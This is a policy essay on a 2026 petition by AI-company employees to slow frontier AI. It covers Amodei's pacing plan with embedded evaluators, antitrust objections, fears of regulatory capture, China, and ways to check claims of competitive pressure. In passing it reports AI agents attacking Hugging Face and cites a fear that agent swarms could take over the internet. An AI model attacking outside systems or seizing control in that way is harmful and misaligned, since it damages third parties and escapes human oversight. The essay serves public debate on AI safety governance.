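On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, many employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing this down, but didn't yet call for a slowdown.

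AI insiders who petitioned Washington for a way to slow AI claim that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The petition had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

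The agreement among so many competitors' employees is striking, but those at OpenAI and Anthropic were hardly defying their employers, since both companies endorsed the petition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the wording. Meta's chief scientist took more of a risk. On the day he signed, his boss Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

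The signatories described pressure to keep developing quickly, but didn't claim that their employers had skipped tests or hidden defects. Slowing down is also a safeguard, so the petition is evidence of a motive to weaken that safeguard. The petition may also have had a use beyond its request to Washington. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge would matter if companies hold back only when they expect their rivals to, as in one range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

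Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that some employees went further in early September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving because he didn't want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly."

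Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he believed the company was trying its best.

Coxon's statement is more credible because he gave up his job, and Hubinger's because he criticised his employer while still working there. But neither named a safeguard that Anthropic had cut, so everything they wrote could be true even if Anthropic tests its models as carefully as anyone knows how.

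### Amodei's plan

Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on September 12, 2026. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

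His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators "employee-like access", so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI may improve, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

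Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow. OpenAI also said it wouldn't go public that year while it continued its safety work.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but on September 29 he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although *Super Intelligence,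 Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the United States had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. By early December, one company had carried out part of the first step, while the limits on speed, which would do most to end a race, were still a proposal.

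### May competitors agree to slow down?

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026), an Associated Press report, explains that they oppose a private agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept a company slowing down by itself, and companies asking for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law.

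The German carmakers' pact on smaller AdBlue tanks showed why such agreements between companies deserve distrust. But if competitive pressure is as strong as the petition's signatories claim, leaving each company to restrain itself will often fail. A law that sets the same limits for every company would avoid both problems, because none would have to make a private deal.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies could start without one. He is right about embedded evaluators, which each company can invite on its own, but a joint speed limit is much closer to what the plaintiffs object to. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition.

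### Protecting the leaders

Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Over the summer, Amodei proposed a federal agency that could block dangerous releases, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman proposed an international forum that certifies companies and countries. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

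Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues against Amodei in particular. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that the money to match the engineers' pay might come from people with a stake in the company. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work inside banks because the government requires it.

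The point about evaluators is stronger. In the Gujarat trial, auditors became far more honest once factories stopped choosing and paying them. Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, which would answer part of the objection. Until then, Anthropic can set the terms for its own evaluators.

The suspicion about motives is harder to settle, because a rule can be useful and also suit the company that proposes it. Some of Amodei's positions count against the suspicion. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company mainly seeking protection would probably want the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, strongly agrees with both positions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). However, Amodei supports liability for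 negligence, which applies when a company fails to take reasonable care. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, this kind of liability leaves firms with a reason to keep quiet about bad test results, while strict liability removes that reason.

Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, asking why executives would want regulation that could drive their companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Both complaints could be partly right, since a rule may cost the leading companies a lot and their smaller rivals even more.

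### Would China slow down?

The US administration's main argument against a pause is that China would overtake America. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, because "the Chinese won't pause." The petition's signatories partly concede this. They say that countries, too, face competitive pressure, so they want an international effort.

Amodei replies that slowing progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country with a deterrent. He also wants to keep export controls, and Mowshowitz agrees that America's lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. China seems unconvinced and called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

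How much the United States can safely slow down depends on its lead and on whether it can verify what China does, and nobody has tested either by making an agreement. But Bessent's argument is about speed, which is a poor reason to withhold bad test results, delay telling the victim of a breach or stop evaluators from examining a model while work on it continues. These measures take some time and money, but probably not enough to decide a contest between countries.

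### How much to believe

Insiders are the best witnesses to competitive pressure because they attend the meetings where companies set release dates. But "competition forces us to" is also a convenient belief for an executive, because it presents a choice as a necessity and shifts responsibility to rivals or the government. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, gave the obvious reply to the petition: "It is their company. They could just stop."

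Experts interviewed for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) answer that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals. This is a good argument against stopping for years, but it is less convincing against short delays, since OpenAI paused some of its model development after the Hugging Face attack and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for anyone else.

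Companies' political actions can also contradict what their leaders say. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accused technology companies of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI might have objected to the details of those bills while supporting audits in principle, and it asked California for a stricter law. But a company that says it can't be careful alone has an especially weak excuse for opposing rules that would also bind its competitors.

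Amodei also offers evidence for the race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that applicants may praise a practice just to fit in, which would give rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits. A larger problem is that Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so nobody can check whether a competitor adopted anything.

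Accounts of a race to the bottom are also hard to check. A claim like "We are under intense pressure" is almost impossible to disprove. "We cut this test from six weeks to one because a competitor was about to launch" would be much easier to check, because it specifies which test was cut, by how much and why. Evaluators could compare it with the company's test schedules and internal messages, provided they can publish what they find and the company can't dismiss them for it.

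Researchers could also survey employees anonymously about whether their team had shortened or skipped a safety test in the past six months, and why, instead of asking experts about the next five years. They should ask the same questions about tests that teams added or lengthened, since otherwise the survey could only find evidence that testing had been cut.

Executives who say they would slow down if their rivals did could put this in writing, with a specific trigger that outsiders can verify. Anthropic's policy already contains similar promises, but their triggers are too vague for outsiders to check. Lobbying is easier to check, because a company can publish its position on each bill and the amendments it asked for, and anyone can compare these with its chief executive's essays.
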